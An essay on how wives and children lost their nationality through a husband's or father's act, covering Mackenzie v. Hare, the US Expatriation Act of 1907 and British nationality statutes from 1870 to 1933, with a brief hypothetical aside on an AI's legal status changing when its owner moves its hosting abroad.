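# Loss of a wife's or child's nationality through another person's act, and what it implies for an owner who moves an AI abroad

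## What does it mean to lose a nationality through someone else's act?

Ethel Mackenzie was born in California and had never lived anywhere else. She married a British subject there in August 1909. In January 1913 the San Francisco election commissioners refused to register her as a voter, saying that she had taken her husband's nationality by marrying him and was no longer an American citizen.

Her husband also lived in California and meant to stay, according to the agreed facts in *Ethel Mackenzie v. John Hare*, the lawsuit she brought over the refusal. The US Supreme Court ruled against her in 1915 and upheld the law behind the refusal, the Expatriation Act of 1907. Her position was not rare. Hacker (2014), in *When Saying 'I Do' Meant Giving Up Your Citizenship*, describes court records from across the United States in which American-born women, some of whom had probably never left their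 hometown, swear allegiance to the country of their birth to become its citizens again.

Derivative loss is the loss of a nationality because of another person's act or change of status. For much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, it was the ordinary rule for wives and children. The legal scholar Helen Irving, in *Citizenship, Alienage and the Modern Constitutional State* (2016), traces the rule for wives to the French Civil Code of 1804 and says it spread from there across Napoleonic Europe and, by the mid-nineteenth century, to most of the world. She cites a 1937 survey of seventy countries in which only fourteen let a woman who married a foreigner keep her nationality without qualification. No country took away a man's nationality for marrying a foreign woman. Children were in much the same position as wives. Harrington (2025), in a paper for a UN expert meeting, calls the nationality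 of both "derivative and dependent" on a father or husband.

### What nationality gives a person

Nationality is the legal bond between a person and a state. "Citizenship" usually means the same thing, but some laws separate the two. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Women's Equality and Nationality in International Law* (2000) explains that, under such laws, nationality is membership of a state as other states see it, and citizenship is full membership within the state. A person can therefore be a national without being a citizen. Each state decides who its nationals are. Most give nationality at birth to people born in the territory or descended from a national, and also allow people to acquire it later through a legal procedure called naturalisation.

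Nationality has two main functions in international law, according to the International Law Association. The first is protection abroad. International law traditionally gives rights to states and not to individuals, so when one state wrongs a foreigner, it is the foreigner's own state that has standing to complain. The second is admission. A state must let its nationals in and let them live there, whereas it may refuse foreigners and, within limits, expel them. States owe this duty to one another as well as to their nationals, because a country that shut out its own nationals would leave another country unable to send them home.

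Many rights and services inside a state also depend on nationality. The UN Division for the Advancement of Women's *Women, nationality and citizenship* (2003) lists some that a state may reserve for nationals or limit for aliens (the legal term for people who live in a state without its nationality), including voting, public office, work, education, health care, land ownership and legal aid. These restrictions vary by country, but an alien's right to stay is conditional everywhere.

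A woman who lost her nationality by marriage and stayed where she was kept her home but lost her unconditional right to live in the country. The UN Division for the Advancement of Women points out that if local law already restricted what women could own or inherit, she might depend entirely on her foreign husband. The harm varied, and Irving finds that the practical effects were often minor. Some wives gained, because they received the husband's nationality without applying for it, and with it a secure right to live in his country. Even so, many of the women affected described the change as an injury, the loss of a home or of part of themselves.

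The worst outcome was statelessness. A stateless person is someone whom no state considers its national under its own law. That definition comes from a 1954 treaty, and *Guidelines on Statelessness No. 5* (2020) treates it as binding on states generally. The guidelines were issued by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, whose mandate includes reducing statelessness. A stateless person has no automatic right to live in any country, usually lacks the papers to cross a border lawfully, and has no government to take up her case.

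### Renunciation, deprivation and loss by operation of law

A person can stop being a national in three basic ways. In renunciation, the person gives up the nationality. In deprivation, the authorities decide to withdraw it, for example because the person obtained it by fraud. In loss by operation of law, also called loss *ex lege*, nationality ends when a condition in the statute is met, without any decision by an official.

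The effect on the person depends largely on whether an official decides to withdraw the nationality or the law removes it automatically. An official's decision has a date and a reason, and the person can contest it. Automatic loss may not come to light until the person applies for a passport or tries to vote. Irving notes that women often did not know how marriage would affect their citizenship.

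The terms are not fully settled. A report to the UN Human Rights Council observes that one state may make a ground automatic while another leaves it to officials' discretion. The 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness uses "loss" when nationality ends automatically and "deprivation" when officials initiate it, but the 1997 European Convention on Nationality uses "loss" for both. In UNHCR's reading, the ban on arbitrary deprivation covers both kinds, so states cannot escape it by making a rule automatic.

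De Groot and Vink (2014) give a finer classification in *A Comparative Analysis of Regulations on Involuntary Loss of Nationality in the European Union*, sorting the grounds for loss in national laws into fifteen numbered modes. Most concern something the person did or failed to do, such as renunciation (L01), permanent residence abroad (L02), acquisition of a foreign citizenship (L05) or fraud (L09). Two modes are clear exceptions, in which a person loses their nationality because a parent (L11) or a spouse or registered partner (L12) has lost theirs.

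Ethel Mackenzie's case does not fit L12, because her husband kept his nationality. She lost her citizenship by marrying a man who was already British. The 1961 Convention also treats these two kinds of loss separately. Article 5 covers loss through a change in personal status, such as marriage or adoption, and Article 6 covers loss by the spouse or child of someone who has lost or been deprived of a nationality. Under both articles, a person can lose a nationality only if they have or acquire another.

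All of these are derivative loss in the wide sense, but they differ on consent. Mackenzie chose to marry, and the Supreme Court relied on that fact, calling marriage a condition "voluntarily entered into, with notice of the consequences." The argument has some force, since she could have kept her citizenship by staying single, but it does not support everything the Court concluded from it. She agreed to marry but had no way to decline the loss of citizenship that the law attached to marriage. Irving stresses that the state neither sought nor required a woman's consent to the loss itself. The purest cases of losing a nationality through someone else's act are those of a child and of a wife whose husband naturalised abroad ten years into the marriage. The wife did not have even Mackenzie's choice, at least not about the nationality her husband would later take, and neither did the child.

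### Coverture and the unity of family nationality

In English-speaking countries, the rule for wives drew on coverture, the common-law doctrine that merged a married woman's legal identity into her husband's. The judge William Blackstone gave its classic statement in *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, whose first volume appeared in 1765: "By marriage, the husband and wife are one person in law." He derived practical rules from this premise. A man could not make a contract with his wife, because he would be contracting with himself. Her movable property became his. She could sue over an injury only with his agreement and in both their names, and he had to pay for her necessities. The merger was never complete, since a court could still convict and punish her separately for a crime.

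Coverture, the doctrine that husband and wife were one legal person, cannot fully explain why a wife's nationality followed her husband's. The Supreme Court relied on it in Mackenzie's case, calling the identity of husband and wife "an ancient principle of our jurisprudence." But Britain had coverture long before Parliament introduced the nationality rule for British women in 1870, and the first statute to contain the rule was French. The doctrine's history is also less straightforward than the Court implied. The National Constitution Center's introduction to Blackstone describes his version as a new synthesis that drew selectively on older practice and left less to wives. Lawyers also disagreed about the age of the nationality rule. A committee of the International Law Association traced it in 1924 to "early Christian times", while others thought it was recent.

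Countries with and without coverture shared a broader principle, the unity of family nationality, under which husband, wife and minor children should have one nationality, normally the husband's. De Groot and Vink describe how nearly all nationality laws once applied this principle. A foreign woman who married a citizen generally acquired his citizenship, and a female citizen who married a foreign man lost hers. If the husband later changed nationality, his wife's nationality changed too, and in most cases so did the children's. In countries that conferred nationality by descent, the couple's children took the shared nationality at birth.

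Supporters of the principle wanted each household to have a single allegiance. Nationality carried a duty of loyalty, so if two states went to war, a husband and wife with different nationalities could owe loyalty to opposing sides. Military service added to this worry and also made citizenship seem like a matter for men. The loyalty argument supports spouses having the same nationality but doesn't explain why the wife should be the one to change hers. According to the UN Division for the Advancement of Women, that followed from the assumption that the husband would make the important decisions for the family, including where it lived.

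Irving's earlier paper *When Women Were Aliens* (2012) names the government aims that overrode a woman's independent status: single citizenship, family unity, diplomatic convenience and comity between states (respect for one another's laws). Until well after the Second World War, most states regarded dual nationality as an evil, because a person with two nationalities might owe service to two governments or draw them into a dispute over her protection. The Supreme Court had similar concerns when it said that marriage to a foreigner, like a move abroad, "may involve national complications."

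These concerns are real, but they support a narrower rule than the one most states adopted. If the aim is to prevent dual nationality, a woman needs to lose her old nationality only when she gains a new one. France adopted this rule in 1889 and Japan in 1898. By 1937, according to a survey Irving cites, twenty-five states took away a wife's nationality only if she acquired her husband's, while at least fifteen still took it away regardless.

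The absolute rule was meant to spare states complications, but it was flawed because a state can withdraw its own nationality but cannot confer another state's. The British Act of 1870 "deemed" a married woman to be a subject of her husband's state, and the American Act of 1907 declared that she "shall take the nationality of her husband", but whether she did depended on foreign law. If her husband was stateless, or his country did not naturalise foreign wives, she lost one nationality and gained none, and no state was bound to admit her. Irving reads the wording as an expulsion phrased as an acquisition, which seems right, because the loss took effect whether or not she acquired her husband's nationality.

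### Weights, hosting and owner

An artificial intelligence's legal status could in principle also change because of someone else's act. A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds, which people can copy between computers like any other file. Hosting a model means storing and running its weights on computers in a particular place, usually a data centre. The owner is the person or company with legal control over the weights and their hosting. An owner who wants cheaper electricity or lighter regulation can copy the weights to servers in another country and delete the originals, and users may not notice. This case is hypothetical, and whether any AI has a nationality is a separate question. But every nationality law needs a connecting factor, a fact that ties someone to a state, such as birthplace, parentage or residence. For an AI, one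 candidate is the place of hosting. Under a law that used this factor, an AI could become a foreigner or stateless because its owner had moved it to a data centre abroad.

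## How did American women lose their citizenship by marrying foreigners?

Ethel Mackenzie lost her citizenship under a rule that was less than three years old when she married. Since 1855, a foreign woman who married an American man had generally become an American automatically. Until 1907, no statute covered American women who married foreign men. Courts and officials disagreed about these women's status, but most treated them as citizens if they stayed in the United States.

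### The law before 1907

Section 2 of *An Act to secure the Right of Citizenship to Children of Citizens* (1855) made a foreign woman an American citizen if she married one, provided that she "might lawfully be naturalized under the existing laws." The historian Candice Lewis Bredbenner reports in *A Nationality of Her Own* (1998) that Congress modeled the rule on a British statute. She describes these wives, who took no examination and swore no oath, as the first and only adults to receive American citizenship through someone else.

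The Supreme Court interpreted the proviso narrowly in *Kelly v. Owen* (1868), a dispute between a dead man's widow and his two sisters over his estate. The sisters argued that their brother had not yet been a citizen when he married, so he could not have made his wife one. The Court ruled for the widow and said the proviso concerned only race, since the law then allowed only white immigrants to naturalise (Congress later added people of African descent). Most judges concluded that a wife did not have to meet the other conditions, such as five years' residence. The ruling also meant that a man who naturalised after his wedding made his wife a citizen too, which later mattered to Mackenzie.

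Many women gained from the 1855 Act. It saved some from statelessness and, in later years, from deportation. In states where aliens could not inherit land, it allowed a wife to inherit from her husband. But she could not decline the citizenship it gave her. Bredbenner quotes a federal official who said that a wife might "protest ever so formally" without effect, because the statute rested on public policy and "not on the ground of the wife's consent." When American women lost their citizenship by marrying foreigners, the Supreme Court later justified the loss on the opposite ground, that they had agreed to it.

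At first there was some doubt whether a citizen could give up her nationality at all. In *Shanks v. Dupont* (1830), the Supreme Court held that marrying an alien did not end a woman's native allegiance. Justice Joseph Story wrote that nobody could "put off their allegiance" without the government's consent, a passage the U.S. Supreme Court (1915) quoted in Mackenzie's case. Congress gave its consent in 1868, when it declared that all people have a right of expatriation, meaning a right to give up their nationality. The declaration did not settle whether marrying a foreigner was a way of exercising that right.

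Lower courts disagreed. In *Comitis v. Parkerson*, a federal court held that even if the 1868 declaration applied to Americans, they could expatriate themselves only by leaving the country and settling elsewhere. Lawyers on the other side cited *Pequignot v. Detroit*, another federal case, for the view that a woman who married a foreigner took his nationality wherever she lived.

The State Department's practice was closer to *Comitis*. In 1876 Secretary of State Hamilton Fish observed that nobody had "incontrovertibly established" that an American woman lost her citizenship by marrying. The department generally regarded a wife who stayed in the United States as a citizen. If she moved permanently to her husband's country, it usually refused her a passport, but Bredbenner describes her citizenship as suspended rather than revoked. About seven years before the 1907 Act, a federal court ruled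 that an American-born wife living abroad had become an alien. But the judge stressed that she had left the country, and that marriage would not have been enough without a move abroad or some similar act.

### The Expatriation Act of 1907

The new rule came from a review of nationality law as a whole. President Theodore Roosevelt had asked a small group of experts in international law to recommend changes, and they reported in 1906. The government wanted fewer dual nationals, and fewer people who naturalised, went home and then called on American consuls for help. Hostility to immigration was also growing, and arrivals reached a record 1,285,349 in 1907. The experts wanted citizenship to depend more on living in the United States for naturalised citizens and their children, but recommended that residence should make no difference for American women with foreign husbands.

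Congress adopted the advice within a year, with almost no public debate. According to Bredbenner, some members wrongly believed they were confirming the State Department's existing practice. Women's organisations did not campaign against the measure before it passed, and perhaps did not know of it. The press had shown some hostility to American women who married foreigners, mainly towards heiresses who married European noblemen. Representative Charles McGavin of Illinois mocked women who wanted to be "Countess Spaghetti or Macaroni." But most of the women the Act affected had married ordinary immigrants.

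Section 3 of the *Expatriation Act of 1907*, reprinted by Immigration History, provided that "any American woman who marries a foreigner shall take the nationality of her husband." Marriage alone was enough, even if the woman stayed in the country, swore no allegiance to another state and did not intend to give up her citizenship. No official had to decide her case, and she lost her citizenship even if she did not acquire her husband's. The rule applied to naturalised as well as native-born women.

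Officials also applied section 3 to women who had married before March 1907. They argued that these women had meant to give up their citizenship by marrying foreigners, and that Congress was only belatedly recognising this. Bredbenner finds this unpersuasive, and it is hard to see how it could be right. The State Department itself considered a woman who married an Englishman in Chicago in 1900 and stayed there to be an American, so she had good reason to think she still was one.

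The loss lasted as long as the marriage. After death or divorce ended the marriage, section 3 gave the woman three ways to resume her citizenship. If she was abroad, she could register as an American with a US consul within one year or return to live in the United States. If she was already living in the United States, she only had to stay. These generous terms show that Congress did not regard the women as permanently disloyal.

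During the marriage, though, federal law barred a wife from applying for naturalisation separately from her husband. She became a citizen again under the 1855 rule if he naturalised, and otherwise remained an alien. The Equal Justice Initiative points out that federal law barred virtually all Asian immigrants from naturalising, so a woman who married one could not regain her citizenship through him. It calls her loss permanent. That is accurate for a couple who stayed together, but the wording of section 3 would still have allowed her to resume her citizenship if she was widowed or divorced.

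Section 2 of the same Act, which dealt with citizens generally, instead based loss of citizenship on the person's own acts. A citizen lost his citizenship when he became "naturalized in any foreign state in conformity with its laws," or when he took an oath of allegiance to a foreign state. Section 2 also covered naturalised Americans who went back to their native country for two years or lived elsewhere abroad for five. Each of these acts was evidence of a tie to another country. Someone who naturalised abroad also gained a new nationality. An oath alone did not guarantee one, but the person who took it had declared allegiance to another country. Mackenzie had made no such declaration to Britain, and her only connection with it was her husband.

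### *Mackenzie v. Hare*

Mackenzie's lawsuit was also part of the campaign for women's votes. According to the National Park Service's *Ethel C. Mackenzie*, she joined the Club Woman's Franchise League around 1911, the year Californians narrowly approved women's suffrage. She worked on the drive to register women as voters but then could not register herself. Her husband was willing to become an American, which would have restored her citizenship without a lawsuit, but she wanted to challenge the law. She said that recovering her own citizenship through him "would still avail nothing to other women."

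She asked the California courts for a writ of mandamus, an order compelling officials to carry out a duty, in this case putting her on the register. The state's supreme court refused, and she took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which heard it in November 1915.

Her lawyer, Wilbur U'Ren, first argued that section 3 did not apply to her, because the Act's history and committee report suggested that Congress had been thinking only of Americans abroad. If section 3 did apply to women who had never left the country, he argued, it was unconstitutional. The Fourteenth Amendment had made her a citizen by birth, and she could lose that status only as a punishment for crime or by voluntary expatriation, which meant emigrating with the intention of transferring her allegiance. He cited a Kentucky decision that no act of the legislature "can denationalize a citizen without his concurrence," and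 the Supreme Court's statement in *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* that Congress's power over naturalisation is a power to confer citizenship, not to take it away.

The election commissioners' lawyers replied that, under international principles, marriage transferred a woman's allegiance whether or not she moved. They cited French, Dutch, Russian and Ottoman law, and claimed that a wife took her husband's nationality "in all the countries of the world." This was an exaggeration, because France, one of their own examples, had since 1889 taken away a wife's nationality only if she acquired her husband's.

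Justice Joseph McKenna delivered the Court's opinion on 6 December 1915. He quickly rejected the argument about what Congress had meant. Section 3 applied to "any American woman" and had no geographic limit, and he held that judges could not add one based on debates or committee reports. The remaining question was whether Congress had the power to pass the section.

McKenna began with foreign relations. The Constitution does not expressly authorise Congress to end anyone's citizenship, but he reasoned that the United States has the implied powers of a sovereign nation, especially powers over its dealings with other countries. He said that the Court would "hesitate long before limiting or embarrassing such powers."

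He then turned to the identity of husband and wife, the old principle behind coverture. He admitted that the law had relaxed it a good deal, but maintained that the couple's closeness and shared interests could make it a matter of public concern to merge their identities and "give dominance to the husband." He thought the principle had a purpose in domestic policy and an even greater one in international policy.

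Up to this point the opinion could have supported a very broad power over citizenship, but McKenna wrote that the Court had no need to assert any extensive power over the right of citizenship or to disagree with the cases Mackenzie cited. He then wrote that it "may be conceded" that Congress cannot change a person's citizenship arbitrarily, by which he meant "without the concurrence of the citizen." The rest of the case depends on this concession. Both the idea and the word "concurrence" match the Kentucky decision that U'Ren had quoted.

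McKenna held that Section 3 passed this test because Mackenzie had married voluntarily and with notice of the consequences. Her lawyers had warned that on this reasoning Congress could treat any lawful act as a renunciation of citizenship. McKenna answered that marriage to a foreigner was special because, like a citizen's move abroad, it could entangle the government in disputes with other countries. Congress could therefore treat it as equivalent to expatriation for as long as the marriage lasted. He concluded that it was as voluntary as expatriation and that "its consequence must be considered as elected."

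The Court affirmed the judgment against her, and no justice wrote in her favour. Justice James McReynolds thought the Court had no jurisdiction and should have dismissed the case.

The concession about concurrence is weaker than a ruling. A judge writes "It may be conceded" to accept a point for the sake of argument, and the Court never had to decide whether Congress could take away citizenship without a voluntary act. But the concession let McKenna avoid a direct conflict with the authorities Mackenzie cited, including *Wong Kim Ark*, and it meant that he needed her consent, or something that could pass for it, to uphold the law.

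Mackenzie regained her citizenship by the route she had first declined, her husband's naturalisation. He applied on 8 March 1916, three months after the decision, and when the authorities accepted his application she automatically became an American again. His choice to naturalise changed her legal status, just as his nationality had when she married him.

### Consent to the marriage and consent to the loss

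McKenna's argument works only if Mackenzie's consent to marry also counts as consent to lose her citizenship. This view has some merit, because marriage has always carried legal consequences that the couple did not negotiate, such as duties of support and rights of inheritance. Nobody thinks a husband can escape the duty to support his wife by saying that he agreed only to the wedding. A person who enters a legal status with fixed terms might fairly be said to accept them.

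This reasoning applies to every voluntary act. Congress could pass a law ending the citizenship of anyone who studied abroad or worked for a foreign company, and anyone who then did so would have acted voluntarily and with notice. McKenna saw this difficulty, so he added that marriage to a foreigner can cause international complications. That gives the government a reason to want the loss, but it does not show that the woman agreed to it, and she had insisted all the way to the Supreme Court that she had not. If a good enough reason could replace her agreement, the concession would protect nobody, since a government that withdraws someone's citizenship can nearly always give a reason. McKenna comes close to admitting that she did not agree when he writes that the loss "must be considered as elected", because there would be no need to consider it elected if she had in fact elected it.

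The claim about notice was accurate for Mackenzie only in a formal sense. She married in 1909, when the Act was in force, and the law presumes that people know it. Many women did not. A family history on the website Bunk tells of a woman named Ida who offered in 1922 to act as a witness for her husband's naturalisation, and learned she was not a citizen only when officials turned her down. Women who had married before the Act lacked even formal notice, because there was no such rule when they married. Bredbenner observes that the Court could avoid their situation because of the date of Mackenzie's wedding. It is hard to see how section 3 could have been valid for them on the Court's own reasoning.

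The comparison with moving abroad is also weak. A citizen who settles permanently in another country comes under its laws and may ask both governments for protection, so the risk of a dispute is real. Ethel Mackenzie lived in the state where she was born, with a husband who meant to stay there. Britain had no obvious reason to get involved in her affairs, and the opinion does not give one. Before 1907, the State Department had dealt with the risk by considering where a wife lived. Under the Act, residence no longer mattered, so women like Mackenzie who had stayed at home also lost their citizenship, even though the government's interest in avoiding disputes was weakest in their case.

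The treatment of men is the hardest fact to reconcile with the Court's reasoning. An American man who married a foreigner had also acted voluntarily, and his marriage also connected an American household with another country, yet he kept his citizenship. His marriage avoided the complications of mixed nationality because the 1855 Act usually made his wife an American. Congress could have given an American woman's foreign husband her nationality in the same way, but it chose not to. According to the historian Linda Kerber, quoted in MPR News' *That time American women lost their citizenship because they married foreigners*, the difference reflected a belief that a foreign woman who married an American had shown good sense, while an American woman who married a foreigner had been disloyal.

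If marrying a foreigner were really a way of giving up citizenship, men who did it would have lost theirs too. The federal official's explanation of the 1855 Act, that it rested on public policy and not on the wife's consent, explains section 3 better. The Court was right that a change of citizenship needs the citizen's concurrence, but that principle should have led it to decide for Mackenzie. Congress abandoned the rule in stages from 1922, and the Supreme Court later required much clearer evidence that a citizen meant to give up citizenship.

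### What the women lost

Bredbenner estimates that thousands of women lost their citizenship under the Act. The effects depended on where a woman lived, what work she did and which country her husband came from. Mackenzie lost her vote. An alien wife might also lose her job or be unable to take one, since some occupations were closed to aliens, including public school teaching in some places. Many public-assistance programmes excluded her. The government could refuse to let her back in if she went abroad, and in some circumstances could deport her.

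In states where women could vote, the two marriage rules together meant that a woman born abroad who had married an American could register in a town, even if she had arrived recently and spoke no English, while a woman born in that town who had married an immigrant could not. Suffragists made much of this comparison, and some used it to stir up resentment of immigrants as much as to defend the women who had lost their citizenship.

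The consequences became much more serious in 1917, when the United States went to war with Germany. The government classed a woman as an "alien enemy" if her husband was a citizen of one of the Central Powers, the alliance that included Germany and Austria-Hungary. Kerber explains that American-born women who had married Germans had to register as enemy aliens, like German immigrants who had not naturalised. MPR News refers to hundreds of women affected by the law in this period.

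Many of them also lost property. The Alien Property Custodian, the official who seized enemy-owned assets, took their holdings on the assumption that a wife's loyalty followed her husband's. Bredbenner puts the total at more than $25 million, all of it from women who had once been American citizens.

Representative Jeannette Rankin introduced a bill to let women living in the United States keep their citizenship when they married foreigners. Ellen Spencer Mussey, a founder of the Washington College of Law, had drafted it. In December 1917, she told a House committee that the government regarded an American-born woman as an enemy if she had married a German before the war, but not a German-born woman who had married an American. Harold Knutson of Minnesota was unmoved and asked whether a wealthy American wife might secretly pass millions to a husband who was a German spy.

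His worry was not absurd in wartime, but it does not justify the rule. An American's German-born wife with relatives in the German army might also have sent money to the enemy, but she was free to keep her money. The government's test depended only on the nationality of a woman's husband, not on her sympathies, her birthplace or how long she had lived in the country.

The war also shows how limited the Court's idea of notice was. An American woman who married a German immigrant in 1910 could have learned from the statute that she would lose her citizenship, but not that seven years later her own country would treat her as an enemy and take her property. Yet members of the committee described the loss as her choice. John Raker of California, who supported votes for women, called marriage to a foreigner a "clear, open, broad daylight, voluntary surrender of citizenship." Kate Devereaux Blake,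 a witness, told him that he was speaking as a man who was safe in his citizenship: "You have your citizenship; we love ours." The committee shelved the bill.

In 1931 Lillian Larch, an American-born widow in Detroit who had lost her citizenship by marrying a foreigner, applied to the city for help in supporting her family. Her application brought her to the attention of the immigration authorities, who decided to deport her and three of her children. Congress had by then repealed section 3, but Hacker explains that women who had already lost their citizenship had to petition for naturalisation to get it back. The repeal had also ended the rule that let a widow regain her citizenship just by staying in the country. The government gave Larch one day to prepare, then sent the family to Ontario, where she had no relatives, friends or work.

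## What happened to a wife when her husband changed nationality during the marriage?

A British woman who married a British man could lose her nationality with him if he later became an American, even though, unlike Ethel Mackenzie, she had not married a foreigner.

A woman's decision to marry is weak evidence that she consented to a later change in her nationality. From 1870, British law stated openly that a wife's nationality followed her husband's, so a woman who married after that date might be said to have accepted whatever nationality he later took. But while a woman who married a Frenchman knew which nationality she would get and could decide whether to accept it, a woman who married a fellow Briton would have had to agree in advance to any nationality he might later choose. Women who had married before 1870 had no notice at all, and the Act made no exception for them. Many couples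 probably did decide together to emigrate and take a new nationality, but the rule applied whether or not they had.

### The Naturalization Act 1870

An Act of 1870 let British subjects end their allegiance by becoming citizens of another country, which the Crown had not previously accepted. John Lothrop Motley, the American minister in London, enclosed the full text in *Naturalization Law*, a dispatch to Secretary of State Hamilton Fish. Under section 6 of the Act, a British subject who voluntarily naturalised in a foreign state ceased to be British. Section 10(1) extended this to his wife, who was "deemed to be a subject of the state" to which her husband belonged "for the time being."

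The words "for the time being" meant that the rule applied throughout the marriage, so a wife's nationality changed whenever her husband's did. It made no difference where she lived or whether the foreign state accepted her, although the same section gave children more protection.

She also could not choose a nationality for herself. Section 17 defined "disability" as being an "infant, lunatic, idiot, or married woman." Some people born with two nationalities could give up the British one by formal declaration, but only if they were adults and not under a disability. Section 6 applied the same condition to loss by naturalising abroad, so a wife who took another country's nationality on her own account remained British. Her husband's naturalisation, however, ended her British nationality as well as his own.

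Rules on disability normally protect people. For example, the law does not hold a child to a formal act that he may not understand. If the Act was likewise protecting wives from a rash decision to change nationality, it made little sense to let another person make that decision for them.

Under the Act, she could apply to regain her British nationality only if her husband died, and then on the same terms as any foreigner seeking naturalisation. She needed five years' residence in the United Kingdom or five years' service to the Crown. A Secretary of State could refuse her without giving a reason, and she had no right of appeal.

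Section 6 of the Act gave British subjects who had already naturalised abroad two years to declare that they wished to stay British. Wives did not get a similar right until 1914.

The ministers and lawyers who defended section 10 in 1870 argued mainly from convenience. The Attorney-General admitted that the law could not provide for every hardship, but thought that separate nationalities for husband and wife would raise difficult questions of domicile, the legal home that decides which country's law applies to matters such as marriage. Sir Roundell Palmer, later Lord Chancellor, told the Commons that international law had already settled the point. When the Home Secretary raised the problem of domicile again in 1914, an MP named Hills replied that domicile and nationality are different things, since a person can settle in France and remain British. Hills was right, and his reply answers most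 of the argument from convenience.

### The right to stay British, 1914

In May 1914 the Colonial Secretary, Lewis Harcourt, asked the Commons to approve a Bill that would make naturalisation valid throughout the British Empire. The Bill also restated the rule for wives, and several members objected (Hansard, 1914). T. E. Harvey said that women in east London often married aliens without knowing it, and asked Parliament to stop treating wives as "semi-servile beings." Harcourt promised to consider the point.

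Later, Willoughby Dickinson proposed that a wife should take her husband's nationality only if she declared that she wanted it. The Home Secretary replied that the Dominions had agreed to the Bill as it stood and that such a large change would probably kill it. According to Hansard, the House rejected Dickinson's amendment by 108 to 59. It then accepted a narrower amendment from Harcourt. Hansard records that the House of Lords agreed to the narrower amendment without debate on 5 August, the day after Britain entered the First World War.

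The Hongkong Government Gazette (1915) printed the section in its original form, which still deemed the wife of an alien to be an alien. But if a man ceased to be British during the marriage, his wife could now "make a declaration that she desires to retain British nationality" and so remain a British subject. The section set no time limit for making the declaration.

Parliament had given a choice to women whose husbands became foreigners during the marriage, but not to women who married foreigners. This distinction is right if marrying counts as consent to a change of nationality, because only the women who married foreigners had husbands of a different nationality at the wedding. Sixteen years later, a speaker in the Commons thought the change very significant because it brought back "the possibility of separate nationality for husband and wife" (Hansard, 1930).

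The right was still limited. A wife who said nothing lost her nationality, and the section did not require anyone to tell her she had to act. She could also lose it without gaining another if her husband's new country did not naturalise wives. The Act still listed married women with minors, "lunatics" and "idiots" as people under a disability, even though it now let some wives decide which country they belonged to.

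### The rejected clause of 1918 and the example of Australia

Dickinson tried again on 19 July 1918, during a debate on a wartime Bill to make it easier to revoke immigrants' naturalisation. Under the Bill, a Home Secretary who revoked a man's naturalisation certificate could order that his wife lose her nationality too. The Government had softened this in committee. Under what became section 7A of the *British Nationality and Status of Aliens Act 1914* (1914), a wife who was British at birth could lose her nationality this way only if her own conduct would have justified revoking a certificate, had she held one. This was fairer than punishing her for her husband's conduct, but section 7A replaced the ordinary rules in these cases, so she could not rely on the 1914 declaration. Dickinson protested that no British-born man could lose his nationality for misconduct.

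His new clause went much further. A British woman who married an alien would remain British unless she made a declaration of alienage, and a foreign woman who married a British man would remain foreign unless she applied for a certificate. But for a wife whose husband changed nationality later, the clause only repeated the 1914 declaration. Even the leading reformer in the Commons wrote clearer protection for women who married foreigners than for women whose husbands became foreign after the wedding.

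In Hansard (1918), Dickinson described letters from educated women who had not realised that they would lose their nationality by marrying. He told the House about a British woman who had left her Italian husband because he was cruel. She had lived in England throughout the war, but until shortly before the debate she could not travel or change her address without permission, because she was legally an Italian. His ally Charles Roberts asked whether a wife was "a kind of handbag which the man carries about with him" to and from foreign countries. Roberts pointed out that the law had come to accept that a man's nationality should depend on his own wishes, and he wanted the same for wives.

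Ronald McNeill opposed the clause because he thought it unworkable for a husband and wife to have different nationalities, but he saw some merit in letting each family choose between the husband's and the wife's. The Home Secretary, Sir George Cave, took no position on the merits. He said the Dominions had to be consulted first and promised to refer the question to a committee.

Another member then asked whether a woman would become a Turkish subject if her husband did. Cave at first thought the member meant a woman who married a Turk, and said yes. When the member corrected him, Cave answered "Not at all" and said that the Act already provided for that case. His answer overstated the wife's protection, since the Act protected her only if she made the declaration. The House rejected Dickinson's clause by 49 votes to 21, according to Hansard.

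British ministers repeatedly said they were delaying because they needed the Dominions' agreement, but one Dominion had already tried to depart from the British rule. In 1903 the Australian government introduced a naturalisation Bill with a clause that took away a British woman's nationality if she married an alien. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Opinion Number. 386*, the Senate struck out the clause so that wives could keep their nationality. In 1914 Harcourt assured the Commons that Australia already had the British rule in its own statute. New South Wales had a statute with that rule, but the federal Act did not include it.

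The Senate's decision might not have achieved its purpose, because the British Act of 1870 may have applied in Australia anyway. In 1906 the Attorney-General, Isaac Isaacs, found the point unclear and advised officials to give wives the benefit of the doubt. In 1909 the head of his former department took the opposite view in a case about a widow.

Opinion 386 concerned Mrs A., who was born a British subject and married a German in New South Wales in 1895. An accident had left him with a permanent mental injury, and he was living in an asylum. The 1870 Act classed her with "lunatics" as unable to choose a nationality, but made her nationality depend on her husband, who was incapable of choosing one. The opinion read section 10 as a rule for working out a wife's status, not a ban on changing it, so she could apply for naturalisation herself. A later opinion, the Australian Government Solicitor's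 *Opinion Number. 823*, read the 1914 Act as applying to the Dominions except where it expressly exempted them, and the exemption the opinion cited did not cover the part about wives.

### The 1933 Act

The next change came from the Hague Convention of 1930, which dealt with conflicts between nationality laws, including those that left wives stateless. In Hansard (1933), the Home Secretary, Sir John Gilmour, says that the United States was the most important source of such cases for the Empire. Since 1922, American law had no longer made a foreign woman a citizen because her husband was one. British law still took away such a woman's British nationality, so the American reform, which treated wives as individuals, had left many British wives stateless.

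Parliament responded by rewriting section 10. The official text of the *British Nationality and Status of Aliens Act 1914* (1914) prints the 1933 wording, despite its label, "as it was originally enacted." Under the new subsection (3), a wife no longer lost her British nationality when her husband changed his, unless she acquired his new nationality as a result. The rule also covered wives whose husbands had changed nationality before the Act, so it helped women who were already stateless.

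If she did acquire his new nationality, subsection (4) gave her twelve months to declare that she wished to keep her British nationality. The original Bill would have allowed only six months. The Home Secretary could extend the twelve-month limit in special circumstances, and the wife could make the declaration even if the marriage had ended. The time limit made the rule stricter than the 1914 Act, which had no deadline. Gilmour said that the lack of a deadline had caused considerable difficulties, but did not explain what they were.

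Clement Attlee, for the Labour opposition, called the Bill inadequate because an Englishwoman who married an American would now stay British, while one who married a Frenchman would become French. He thought the injustice was that the law forced a woman to change nationality "without her volition." Sir Gerald Hurst, a Conservative, defended the old principle. He argued that a shared nationality made for happier families, and that a woman who loved a foreigner enough to marry him should take his nationality too. The second point does not apply to a woman who married a fellow Briton. Hurst also made a better, practical argument that if Britain acted alone, some women would have two nationalities, and Britain could not protect them against the other country. But having a second nationality of limited use is better than losing the first against one's will.

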